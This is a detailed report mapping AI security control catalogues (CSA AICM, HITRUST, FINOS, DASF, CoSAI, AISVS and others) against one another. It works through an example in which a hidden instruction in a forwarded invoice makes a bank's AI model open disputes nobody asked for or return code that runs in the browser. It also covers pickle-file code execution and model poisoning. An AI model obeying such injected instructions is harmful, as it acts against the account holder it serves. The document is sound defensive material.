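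Many of the objectives are broad. AIS-11, for example, reads "Establish security boundaries for agents" without specifying what the boundaries should restrict. CSA publishes more detailed guidelines, but it tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures. The bank could use AIS-11 to connect the agent controls in other catalogues, then take a precise test from one of those catalogues.

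#### The Model Security domain

The new domain has 13 controls. The summaries below follow Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| MDS-01 | Secure the training pipeline |
| MDS-02 | Scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage and handover |
| MDS-03 | Document models and keep the documents up to date |
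| MDS-04 | Set minimum requirements for that documentation |
| MDS-05 | Check that the documentation matches the current model |
| MDS-06 | Assess the attacks that each model may face |
| MDS-07 | Harden models against those attacks |
| MDS-08 | Use checksums to detect unauthorised changes to a model |
| MDS-09 | Sign models, and verify the signature when a model changes hands or is loaded |
| MDS-10 | Monitor performance for sudden or unexpected changes |
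| MDS-11 | Prepare for failures of the model and the systems that run it |
| MDS-12 | Assess the risks of open models |
| MDS-13 | Save models in secure formats |

A checksum is a short value computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. MDS-08 requires a checksum comparison at least once a year "or after any change of hands". The auditing guidelines include both checks, although the "or" could be read to mean that the yearly one is enough. Even so, an attacker who altered a stored model the day after a check might go unnoticed for nearly a year. MDS-09 shortens that period by requiring a signature check every time the model is loaded.

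A search of only this domain would miss much of the AI material. Application and Interface Security covers input validation, output validation and agent boundaries, while Logging and Monitoring covers prompt logging. A team looking for defences against prompt injection would need all three domains.

#### Five roles in the supply chain

The AICM divides shared responsibility among five roles, and CSA publishes separate guidelines for each.

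| Role | What it does | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The company that trained the language model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs the platform that integrates and governs models | The cloud platform's AI service |
| Application provider | Builds applications that use models | The bank's software team |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications | The bank departments that rely on the assistant |
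| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | The cloud platform's servers and storage |

As in CoSAI's map, one organisation can have several roles. For MDS-08, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to obtain evidence of integrity checks from the application provider. At the bank, one department would ask another for that evidence. The software team cannot compute a checksum for weights it never receives, so it has to get the evidence from the platform or the model provider.

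#### One control read across its five attributes

MDS-13 reads, "Adopt secure model formats and processes for AI model serialization where applicable." Serialization means saving a model from a computer's memory to a file, and deserialization means loading it back.

Loading a file can run a program hidden inside it. Pickle, a common Python file format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) trace the problem to a 2011 demonstration by Marco Slaviero, who showed that an attacker could use Pickle to run arbitrary code. They also cite an estimate that Pickle accounts for about 55% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An engineer who downloads and loads one of these models could give an attacker the same access to the bank's systems that the engineer has.

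CSA's spreadsheet classifies every control by five attributes. The last column below shows how each attribute would apply to MDS-13, inferred from the control's wording and guidelines.

| Attribute | What it shows | Application to MDS-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Whether the control is specific to AI or also applies to the cloud | Specific to AI, because it concerns model files |
| Applicability and ownership | Which roles are responsible | Model providers save files safely, and platforms and application providers check them before loading |
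| Architectural relevance | Which parts of the system it protects | Stored model files and the software that loads them |
| Lifecycle relevance | When it applies, from preparation to retirement | When a developer saves, converts or deploys a model |
| Threat category | Which of nine kinds of threat it addresses | Mainly an insecure supply chain |

The nine threats are model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, model or service failure, an insecure supply chain, insecure applications and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. ReversingLabs defines them in an article on the first version. Code hidden in a model file could lead to several of these threats, because an attacker who got in through the supply chain might then steal data or stop the service.

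The ownership attribute is the most useful here. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends Safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without executable instructions, and tells platforms and application providers to verify the format before loading a model into production. For AI customers, MDS-13 is "Not Applicable". The bank's assistant calls a hosted model, so the platform loads the model file. But if the software team downloads an open model to produce embeddings, the bank loads the file itself and should check it.

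An auditor could test this with a harmless Pickle file whose only instruction is to create an empty document. The bank's software should refuse to load the file, and the document should not appear. The auditor would have to decide which other formats count as secure, because the control does not list any. "Where applicable" also allows exceptions, which the bank should record with reasons.

In the edition for model providers, the introduction to the official audit steps for MDS-13 says they apply to the orchestrated service provider, apparently by mistake. An auditor examining a model provider should read these steps together with the implementation guidelines for model providers.

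A secure format addresses only part of the risk. Someone could poison a model during training and save it as a Safetensors file. The file would load safely, but the model would still give bad answers. Scanning (MDS-02) and signatures (MDS-09) help with other parts of the risk, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well.

#### The questionnaire and STAR for AI

CSA also publishes the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire with 320 questions about the AICM's controls. A company can use it to assess itself or a supplier. There are more questions than control objectives because some objectives need more than one.

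STAR for AI is CSA's assurance scheme based on the AICM. Its public registry lists participating companies with their levels and the documents they submitted. The current options, from Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, are:

| Option | What the company provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | A completed AI-CAIQ | No outside auditor |
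| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | A completed AI-CAIQ | CSA's automated scoring tool |
| Level 2 | A scored AI-CAIQ, plus ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 | The scoring tool and an outside auditor |

Automated scoring can identify an incomplete or vague answer, but it cannot show that a confident answer is true. If a supplier writes that it checks every model's signature, the buyer still needs a log or a test result.

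A reference to "Level 2" also needs to give the date and the route. When Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it on 20 November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to achieve it, only organisations with ISO/IEC 42001 certification could take part. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes that version as combining the ISO certificate, the questionnaire and its automated score. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes the same arrangement. The additional routes have since made both descriptions out of date.

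The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says the ISO/IEC 42001 route now shows that an organisation has implemented the additional AICM controls and had them assessed. A buyer should ask which controls the auditor tested and which the company only described in the questionnaire.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard's requirements fall into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society domain covers wider harms, such as the use of an agent in a cyberattack.

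Certification involves testing the agent as well as reading the company's policies. At launch, AIUC-1 required outside testers to check for problems such as harmful output, invented facts and unsafe tool calls at least every three months. For the bank's assistant, testers might send emails with hidden instructions and count how often it opens a dispute the account holder did not request. Quarterly tests are better than an annual audit for a product whose model may change several times a year, but a fault introduced just after a test could still last three months.

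AIUC-1 leaves general security, including physical security, staff, employees' devices and business continuity, to other schemes. Bregkou names ISO 27001 for information security, ISO 27701 for privacy, and SOC 2. This division avoids repeating an audit that many suppliers already have. As with HITRUST's standalone AI certificate, though, the bank should ask for separate evidence of general security, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report, and check that its scope includes the systems that run the agent.

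AIUC-1 also lacks some AI-specific subjects. Bregkou found no counterpart to MDS-13 in its Q2 2026 version. Because AIUC-1 changes often, a mapping should name the quarter as well as the standard.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals, deal with risks, check its results and correct its mistakes. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation chooses and maintains safeguards, while a control catalogue lists the safeguards themselves.

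Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank would have to assess the risks of letting its assistant open disputes, decide what to do about them, assign the work and review the results. It might require an employee to approve every dispute above £500, while another bank might accept the risk and require no approval. Both could conform to the standard if they followed a sound process and kept records. A certificate is therefore good evidence of an organised approach to AI but weak evidence that any particular control exists.

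Schellman's *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025) recommends using the AICM to supply the specific controls that an ISO/IEC 42001 management system needs. Schellman audits companies against both, so it benefits when they adopt both. Still, the combination makes sense, because a company can choose safeguards from the catalogue and the management system gives it a reason to keep checking that they work.

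ISO/IEC 42001 also has an annex with 38 controls, so the distinction is not absolute. References such as A.6.2.6 in FINOS's mitigations point to this annex. An organisation compares its safeguards with the list and has to justify any control it leaves out. A mapping should therefore show whether it refers to the annex or to the main clauses. An approval record for a new model version may match a control in the annex, but no single safeguard can match a clause that requires senior managers to review the whole system.

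### AIC4 and EN 304 223

In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud services that use machine learning. ReversingLabs wrongly expands BSI as the British Standards Institution. AIC4's criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. A provider also has to meet C5, BSI's catalogue for ordinary cloud security, and an independent auditor reports on the results.

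This combination resembles the AICM's extension of the CCM, and Bregkou rates AIC4 as the closest match among the five mapped documents. A provider that meets AIC4 has useful evidence about data and robustness. But AIC4 predates today's language-model agents, so the bank would still need to ask about tool permissions and instructions hidden in emails.

EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published it in January 2026, building on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A mapping needs to preserve that difference so that readers don't mistake recommendations for requirements.

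The standard resembles a control catalogue more than it resembles ISO/IEC 42001, because its provisions concern the security of AI systems more than the running of an organisation. It assigns these provisions to roles such as developers, system operators and data custodians. The bank's software team would probably count as both a developer and a system operator, since it built the assistant and runs it.

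## How is one control judged to correspond to another?

To judge whether one control corresponds to another, someone who understands both source documents compares the controls for a stated purpose, picks a relationship from a fixed list, and records the reason. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes how NIST does this.

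Many mappings, like Microsoft's, state only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of an identity governance control mapped to AC-2 (account management). This mapping does not show whether the controls are equivalent or overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other, so the reader still has to study both.

### Purpose and level of detail

The first step is to write down who will use the mapping, why they need it, what kinds of item it compares and in which direction, and how complete it will be. The bank might write, "Our auditors need to know how far evidence for HITRUST's requirements will help show that the assistant meets the AICM." Direction matters because evidence for a strict control may satisfy a looser one, but not the reverse.

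The mapper then chooses a level of detail. Mapping to the 20 families of SP 800-53 is quick but not very informative, while mapping to every control and enhancement can take more time than the result is worth. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for AI in transport, maps in detail, splitting its sources into single obligations before comparing them. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a mapping full of weak ones is hard to use.

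The mapper should also note differences between the documents as a whole. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) warns that control-level mappings can fail unnoticed when the documents differ in legal status, whom they govern, or what they mean by risk. For example, a duty in the EU AI Act and a voluntary outcome in a NIST framework could have the same wording, but only the duty would be legally binding.

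Before judging every pair, the mapper should try a representative sample and ask other experts to review it. This can show that the purpose is unclear or the style unsuitable while changes are still easy to make, and it reduces the effect of one person's bias.

### The four relationship styles

| Style | What it records | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | That two items are related | Pointing readers to more information, or making a first draft |
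| Supportive | Whether one item helps to achieve the other | Comparing similar items, or different but closely related ones |
| Set theory | How much content two items share | Comparing two editions of a standard, or two similar standards |
| Structural | Which item is part of which | Recording the hierarchy within a document |

NIST's public catalogue of mappings accepts the first three, according to Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*.

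#### Set relations

The set theory style treats each control as a set of the things it contains.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | A: log prompts. B: log prompts and replies |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | The same two controls, reversed |
| Equal | The content is the same | A: log prompts. B: keep a record of prompts |
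| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | A: log prompts and replies. B: log replies and tool calls |
| No relationship | They have nothing in common | A: log prompts. B: train staff |

"Subset" can be confusing because a stricter control contains more requirements but fewer systems satisfy it. In *UGAF-ITS*, one obligation is stricter than another when the implementations that satisfy it are a proper subset of those that satisfy the other. NIST instead compares the content of the controls, so the stricter control in the first row is the superset.

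Each relation also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic, semantic or functional. A syntactic comparison considers only the wording, a semantic one considers the meaning, and a functional one considers the results of carrying out the controls. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical statements about managing credentials, one referring to "users" and the other to "individuals". The statements intersect syntactically because each contains a word the other lacks, but they are semantically equal if the two documents use those words for the same people.

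#### Supportive relations

Control A supports control B if applying A, alone or with other controls, achieves all or part of B. The mapper can add one of three properties:

- **Example of:** A is one way to achieve B, but there are others. Comparing the account list with the payroll is one way to find accounts that former employees still hold.
- **Integral to:** A is a necessary part of B. Removing accounts that nobody needs is part of account management.
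- **Precedes:** A must come first but is not part of B. The bank has to identify its AI models before it can test them all.

The style also includes "is supported by" for the reverse direction, "identical" for controls with the same wording, "equivalent" for the same meaning in different words, "contrary" for controls that contradict each other, and "no relationship".

Most set relations convert automatically. "Subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)", "superset of" becomes "is supported by (integral to)", and "equal" becomes "equivalent". "Intersects with" has no automatic conversion because it doesn't show what the overlap consists of, so an expert has to re-examine the pair. Deleting the relationship types turns any mapping into a crosswalk, but nobody can recover them from the crosswalk alone.

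### One logging control under each style

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), AICM control LOG-15 begins "Log and monitor all input events (content and metadata)". Its purpose is to allow auditing and reporting on how people use AI models. HITRUST divides its requirement on the same subject, 12.09abAISecSystem.6, into seven elements for assessors.

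| Subject | AICM LOG-15 | HITRUST requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Content | Exact input (element 1) |
| Details of the request | "Metadata", with no list | Date and time, user account, origin (2–4) |
| Output | Not covered | Exact output (5) |
| Model version | Not named | Required (6) |
| Monitoring | Required | Not covered |
| Care of the logs | Not covered | Retained, protected and sanitised according to policy (7) |

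Applying NIST's styles to this pair gives the following results.

| Style | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Related | Both concern logs of what reaches a model |
| Set theory, syntactic | Intersects with | They share some words, and each has others |
| Set theory, semantic | Intersects with | Only LOG-15 includes monitoring, and only HITRUST includes outputs |
| Set theory, functional | Intersects with | Both produce a record of prompts, but only LOG-15 has anyone watch it |
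| Supportive | LOG-15 supports the HITRUST requirement (example of) | Logging inputs achieves part of it |
| Structural | None between the two | Each belongs to its own catalogue's hierarchy |

"Integral to" would be the wrong choice in the supportive row, because not all of LOG-15 is necessary to meet the HITRUST requirement. Logging inputs is necessary, but the bank could log everything HITRUST lists and never monitor it, which would satisfy HITRUST and fail LOG-15. The HITRUST requirement also supports LOG-15, since evidence for it would cover the logging half of LOG-15.

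The answer changes again if the bank compares LOG-15 with only HITRUST's first element, the exact input. LOG-15 is then a semantic superset, because it covers the input's content as well as metadata and monitoring, but the syntactic relation is still "intersects with". The superset judgement assumes that "content" means the full text, and the mapper should record that assumption. If the bank masks account numbers before it writes the log, it might meet LOG-15 but not the "exact input" element, although HITRUST's seventh element allows for sanitised logs. Scarfone and colleagues also advise sharing such ambiguities, since doing so can help improve the next versions of the documents.

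Several controls may together cover one requirement. In the AICM, LOG-16 covers outputs, LOG-08 covers removing sensitive data from logs, and LOG-10 covers protecting the logs. Each overlaps with the HITRUST requirement, but a list of overlaps does not show whether the controls together cover all of it, so the bank has to check the seven elements one at a time. It could easily miss the model version, which the Cloud Security Alliance mentions in its guidelines for LOG-16 but not in the text of LOG-15 or LOG-16.

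The "contrary" relation is less common, but logging may be an example. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a chapter of a partly translated AISVS draft, calls for logging security metadata "without logging prompt or response content by default". That conflicts with LOG-15 and HITRUST, although "by default" might let the bank choose to log content. Logging moved from chapter 13 in the draft to chapter 12 in version 1.0, so a mapper should check the released wording before recording a contradiction.

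### When relationships chain

It is tempting to join two mappings, so that if A corresponds to B and B to C, A corresponds to C. Whether this works depends on the relationships. Here is a simplified example using LOG-15, the HITRUST requirement, and FINOS's mitigation on version pinning:

- A (LOG-15) = {log inputs, monitor inputs}
- B (HITRUST) = {log inputs, record the model version}
- C (FINOS) = {record the model version, plan a rollback}

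A and B both cover input logging, and B and C both cover recording the model version, but A and C have nothing in common. "Supports" relationships cannot reliably be chained either. LOG-15 helps with one part of the HITRUST requirement, and a different part of that requirement helps with part of the FINOS mitigation.

Subset relations are transitive. If A = {log inputs}, B = {log inputs, log outputs} and C = {log inputs, log outputs, record the model version}, then everything in A is in B and everything in B is in C, so everything in A is in C.

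| A compared with B | B compared with C | Must A and C overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Subset | Yes, A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | Yes, A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Subset | Yes, because both contain B |
| Superset | Intersects | Yes, because A contains the part of B that is in C |
| Subset | Superset | No, they may be separate parts of B |
| Subset | Intersects | No |
| Intersects | Intersects | No |

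The "subset, superset" row is the reason to check matches made through a broad common reference.

Even the valid chains depend on both mappings having the same rationale and the same interpretation of B. Keller and colleagues therefore call items that NIST's comparison tool matches through a shared document "potentially related", and they describe these inferences as neither verified nor authoritative. Even if both relationships are "equal", complying with one item does not necessarily mean complying with the other.

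These matches can still help narrow a search. Keller and colleagues start from requirement 3.4.1 in SP 800-171, a NIST catalogue for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. That requirement maps to CM-8 in SP 800-53, which maps to four items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can start with those four items rather than the whole framework.

### When one document lists risks and the other lists controls

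Set relations cannot link a risk to a control. Prompt Injection is something that can go wrong and LOG-15 is something the bank does, so neither can be a subset of the other. The mapping needs a different relationship, such as "mitigates". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, uses this term to link cloud controls to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. For example, it records that protecting audit records mitigates an attack that disables a system's defences, and adds a comment explaining why. NIST allows mappers to define custom relationship styles when its own do not fit, but encourages them to consult it first.

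Like the links in Databricks' framework, "mitigates" does not show how much a control helps. It also does not show when the control helps. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* links regular monitoring of interactions with a model to Prompt Injection, among other threats, and has a column explaining why each control is relevant. At the bank, monitoring might reveal that a malicious email had made the assistant open disputes, but it would not necessarily stop the first dispute. HITRUST makes this limit clear by classing its logging requirement as detective. A good risk-to-control entry should state whether the control prevents or detects the event, and what risk remains.

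Two controls that mitigate the same risk may have nothing else in common, so a shared link to that risk is a poor reason to match them. For example, logging prompts and having an employee approve disputes both help against prompt injection (LLM01 in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications), but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A mapper can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing a control with the mitigations suggested for a risk. HITRUST does this for its logging requirement, citing, for example, the seventh prevention and mitigation bullet under Improper Output Handling in OWASP's 2025 list. Both are safeguards, so NIST's relations can apply. But HITRUST records only that the source discusses the subject, so the entry is still a crosswalk.

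### Mapping with language models and text similarity

Comparing each of HITRUST's 44 AI requirements with each of the AICM's 247 control objectives would involve 10,868 pairs. At one minute per pair, that would take about 181 hours, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work.

The simplest methods compare words. *SMSI* (2026) describes earlier work by Sahu and Speretta, who used word statistics to suggest which SP 800-53 families suited an organisation's security documents. It concludes that text similarity can support human judgement but not replace it. For example, LOG-15 and LOG-16 are almost identical except that LOG-15 has "input" where LOG-16 has "output", so a word comparison would rate them as near duplicates. But a bank that implemented only LOG-15 would have no log of the assistant's replies. Word comparison is also poor at detecting contradictions, because a control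 that requires prompt logs and one that forbids them use much the same vocabulary.

Embeddings capture more of the meaning, but the passage with the closest embedding may still be the wrong match. *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested both nearest-embedding search and RAG for linking CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, to ATT&CK. RAG produced fewer incorrect mappings and had higher precision, the share of proposed matches that are right. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, reports a study in which large models with RAG did better than small models fine-tuned for the task. CAPEC and ATT&CK both describe attacks, so the first result may not carry over to controls, which can differ in how often something must be done or who must do it.

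*AspisAI* (2026) uses a language model to propose relationships between standards, then applies fixed rules to accept or reject them. The same proposal always gets the same result, but the model's proposals vary, so the system can repeat the process and measure how stable the accepted mappings are. A stable mapping can still be wrong, because the model can make the same mistake every time. The case study also used a simulated energy company with invented evidence, which is much easier than a real audit.

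In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people at judging whether security tasks mitigate attacks. They mapped ATT&CK techniques to 73 tasks for protecting the software supply chain. Two of the researchers independently judged a sample of 150 pairs and settled their disagreements. The team then tested three models from 2024, each with two prompts. They chose GPT-4o mini, prompted without a worked example, which matched the human answer on 82% of pairs and cost 3% as much as the other models.

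With 150 pairs, the margin of error on that figure is about six percentage points. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were truly related. If only 10% were, a program that always answered "no" would score 90%. Someone mapping controls would need separate rates for false matches and missed matches. Newer models may do better, but they need the same test.

The language model was one of four methods in the study. The other three were chaining existing mappings, using ATT&CK's list of mitigations, and drawing on 106 reports about three real attacks. Agreement among the four was only 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Hamer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods complement one another, but it could also mean that some of them produce many wrong matches. Of 4,458 candidate pairs, they kept the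 251 found by at least three methods. In one of their examples of chaining, unsecured credentials are linked to automated security scanning through two NIST documents, but the final mapping does not include that pair.

For an update in August 2026, two researchers independently reviewed 437 of the remaining candidates, and their agreement was 0.85 on a similar scale. The task was easier than starting from scratch because they had the definitions, objectives and assessment questions, and at least two of the methods had already suggested each pair. Even so, a third researcher helped resolve 26 disagreements.

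## Which controls correspond for prompt injection, unsafe output and agent actions?

The catalogues share two main defences: filtering what reaches the model and limiting what it can do if the filter fails. They differ more on human approval, the servers that supply tools, and agents that work together. The comparison below covers version 3 of FINOS's framework, Databricks' DASF 3.0, the AICM 1.1, AISVS 1.0, HITRUST's AI requirements and CoSAI's Risk Map. None of the matches is exact, so evidence for one catalogue usually covers only part of another.

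### One attack and five chances to stop it

Suppose an account holder forwards a supplier's invoice to a bank's AI assistant and asks whether a fee applies. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to dispute every payment the account holder made that month. The assistant's model processes the invoice along with the question and follows the instruction. It then either calls the dispute function or writes a reply containing code, which the bank's website runs in the account holder's browser.

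FINOS calls this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from third-party content rather than the user. As with the malicious email described earlier, the OWASP entries are Prompt Injection (LLM01), Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Tool Misuse (ASI02). Improper Output Handling (LLM10) also applies because the reply contains code.

The bank can intervene at the input, the model's decision, the tool's permissions, human approval, or the output. For each point, the last column of the table shows how the other entry relates to the FINOS mitigation. These labels are judgements about meaning, not official mappings. The table cites AISVS by chapter, but an audit would need a mapping to individual requirements.

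| Point | Entry | What it covers | Relation to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | FINOS MI-17, AI Firewall Implementation and Management | Inspecting and filtering what enters and leaves a model | Reference (LLM01, ASI01) |
| Input | DASF 54, Implement AI guardrails | Blocking unsafe content, personal data, unapproved topics and listed keywords | Intersecting |
| Input | AICM, input validation | Checking input before the model uses it | Subset |
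| Input | AISVS chapter 2 | Tests of input validation | Supporting |
| Input | HITRUST, input filtering | Filtering a model's inputs | Subset |
| Input | CoSAI, Input Validation and Sanitization | "Block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models" | Subset |
| Model decision | FINOS MI-19, Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization | Checking the model's choice of tools, their order and the values it supplies | Reference (LLM01, ASI01, ASI02) |
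| Model decision | DASF 73, Register prompts | Keeping versions of system prompts and validating them | Supporting |
| Model decision | AICM AIS-15 | Differentiating the system's prompts from other input | Supporting |
| Model decision | AISVS chapter 11 | Tests of resistance to deliberate attacks | Supporting |
| Model decision | HITRUST 12.09abAISecSystem.6 | Logging the exact input, the output and the model version | Supporting |
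| Model decision | CoSAI, Adversarial Training and Testing | Making models robust to adversarial input | Supporting |
| Tool permission | FINOS MI-18, Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework | Giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs | Reference (LLM03, ASI02, ASI03) |
| Tool permission | DASF 64, Limit access from AI models and agents | Least privilege, with the option of using the end user's identity | Intersecting |
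| Tool permission | AICM AIS-11 | "Establish security boundaries for agents" | Supporting (MI-18 is one way to meet it) |
| Tool permission | AISVS chapter 9, runtime authorisation | Checking permission when the agent acts | Subset |
| Tool permission | HITRUST, least privilege | Limiting what generative models can reach | Subset |
| Tool permission | CoSAI, Agent Permissions | Least privilege, narrowed again when one agent acts for another | Intersecting |
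| Human approval | FINOS MI-24, Human-in-the-Loop Action Approval Gate | Holding a designated action until an authorised person decides | Reference (LLM03, ASI09) |
| Human approval | DASF 66, Use Human-in-the-loop feedback | Collecting and analysing users' feedback | Supporting |
| Human approval | AICM AIS-11 | As above | Supporting (MI-24 is one kind of boundary) |
| Human approval | AISVS chapter 9, human approval | Approval of high-impact actions | Subset |
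| Human approval | HITRUST 3039.0 | People can evaluate output and intervene before the model acts | Intersecting |
| Human approval | CoSAI, Agent User Control | Users approve actions that change their data or that an agent takes for them | Intersecting |
| Output | FINOS MI-03, User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering | Checking replies for leaks, offensive text, odd formats and excessive length | Reference (LLM10, ASI05) |
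| Output | DASF 54, Implement AI guardrails | Replacing a bad reply with a default message | Intersecting |
| Output | AICM, output validation | Checking output before anyone uses it | Subset |
| Output | AISVS chapter 7 | Tests of output control | Supporting |
| Output | HITRUST 3039.0 | People can evaluate output before relying on it | Supporting |
| Output | CoSAI, Output Validation and Sanitization | "Block, nullify, or sanitize insecure output from AI models" | Intersecting |

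Of the 25 matches, 7 are subsets, 7 intersect and 11 are only supporting. The correspondence is weakest at the model's decision, where all five matches are supporting. The catalogues differ there because no known control ensures that a model will ignore a malicious instruction. The options are to train the model, mark its instructions, check its choice afterwards or record what happened.

The table uses OWASP's 2026 numbers, but some catalogues cite the 2025 edition, and FINOS cites both. Its risk RI-24, on agents that exceed their authority, cites Excessive Agency as LLM03:2026, while MI-24 cites the same risk as LLM06:2025. RI-30, on malicious plugins, cites LLM03:2025, which is Supply Chain. Anyone who copies "LLM03" from the framework without the year could link a control to the wrong risk. CoSAI uses the 2025 numbers, so its LLM06 for Agent Permissions becomes LLM03 in the table, and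 its LLM05 for output validation becomes LLM10.

### Which entries detect malicious input?

MI-17 calls for a system that specifically looks for prompt injection. DASF 54 has a similar purpose but describes four other filters. One blocks harmful content such as hate speech, one detects personal data, one restricts the conversation to permitted topics, and one blocks listed keywords. The forwarded invoice could pass all four, since it concerns payments and doesn't have to contain anything offensive.

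Databricks nevertheless links DASF 54 to its Prompt Injection risk (13.16). The filters may catch some attacks, but turning on all four does not show that a bank can detect injected instructions. To meet MI-17 as well, the bank would need a detector made for that purpose and test results for it.

FINOS describes two kinds of detector: fixed rules, and a second language model that classifies the input before the main model acts on it. Fixed rules work well for text with a known form, such as email addresses, but less well for subtle prompt injection. The second model can catch wording that the rules don't cover, but it adds cost and delay, and its output is also probabilistic. It also processes the untrusted text, so the bank should test whether that text can cause the model to misclassify it.

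AIS-15 instead distinguishes the bank's instructions from everything else the model reads, although the model may still ignore the distinction. FINOS similarly cautions about relying on a system prompt that tells the model what to avoid, because attackers can often bypass it.

The catalogues also differ in which inputs they cover. CoSAI's objective refers to "queries", which a reader might take to mean only what a user types. MI-03 also covers traffic between the parts of an application, including data from other sources. In this attack the harmful input is in the attachment, so a filter that checked only the account holder's question would miss it.

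### Which entries limit a deceived model?

If the model makes a bad request, the permission controls stop other software from carrying it out. In FINOS's design, a "tool manager" sits between the agent and its tools and checks each request before passing it on. MI-18 adds, "A policy held only in the agent's prompt is guidance, not enforcement."

MI-18 and DASF 64 limit different things. Under DASF 64, an agent can use the identity of the person asking, so the bank's assistant could reach only that account holder's records. This would prevent the hidden text from opening disputes on other people's accounts, but not on the account holder's own payments, because account holders are allowed to dispute those.

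MI-18 can reduce the remaining harm. Its suggested limits are based on transaction value, customer sensitivity, time of day and location. The bank could let the assistant open one dispute per conversation, for up to £100, and require approval for anything more. With both controls, the hidden text could cause at most one small false dispute in that conversation.

The customer service agent in FINOS's example roles can read account information but cannot change anything. The bank's assistant does not fit that role because it opens disputes. The bank would need to define a separate role and record why the assistant needs the extra permission.

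Permissions for individual tools may still allow harmful combinations of tools. An agent allowed to read account records and send messages could reveal information from those records. FINOS covers this in MI-19, which includes approved sequences of tool calls and points where a sequence must stop for a person. AIS-11 is broad enough to include such a rule but does not mention it, so a supplier could comply with AIS-11 without restricting sequences of tool calls.

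MI-19 also covers the values the model supplies. Both £20 and £20,000 are valid numbers, so a format check would accept either. The payments software has to compare the amount with the original payment and with the assistant's limit. An auditor can test this by submitting a request just above the limit and confirming that the software rejects it.

CoSAI also has a control called Agent Execution Bounds, which limits the number of tool calls per agent and per session. A limit of three would still let the assistant dispute three payments, but not 30. CoSAI links this control to Unbounded Consumption, not Excessive Agency, so a team that searched the map only for Excessive Agency would miss it. This is a reason to search by the harm the bank wants to prevent as well as by OWASP number.

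### What happens to the output?

A tool request and a reply are both model output, but they need different checks. The payments software should check the account and the amount in a request. The bank's website should treat the reply as text to display, so that the browser does not run any code in the reply.

MI-03 covers harmful content and unexpected formats. A reply that lacks the fixed structure an application expects may be a sign of manipulation. DASF 54 can block a reply and show a default message. CoSAI's entry is closer to OWASP's concern here because it includes making output safe before it reaches an application or a user.

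A content filter alone is a weak defence against code in a reply because it has to recognise every dangerous form. A page that displays all replies as plain text avoids this problem. The bank can test the page by having the model return harmless markup and checking that the browser shows the characters without interpreting them.

Filtering also conflicts with showing a reply word by word as the model produces it. A filter may need the whole reply to judge it, and by then the account holder has read most of it. FINOS describes a compromise in which the application checks the text as it appears and withdraws the reply if it finds a problem. The account holder may still briefly see the problem text, which may be acceptable for a rude answer but not for another customer's account number. The bank might therefore hold replies that draw on account data until the filter has checked them, and stream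 the rest.

### Which catalogues name tool servers and the Model Context Protocol?

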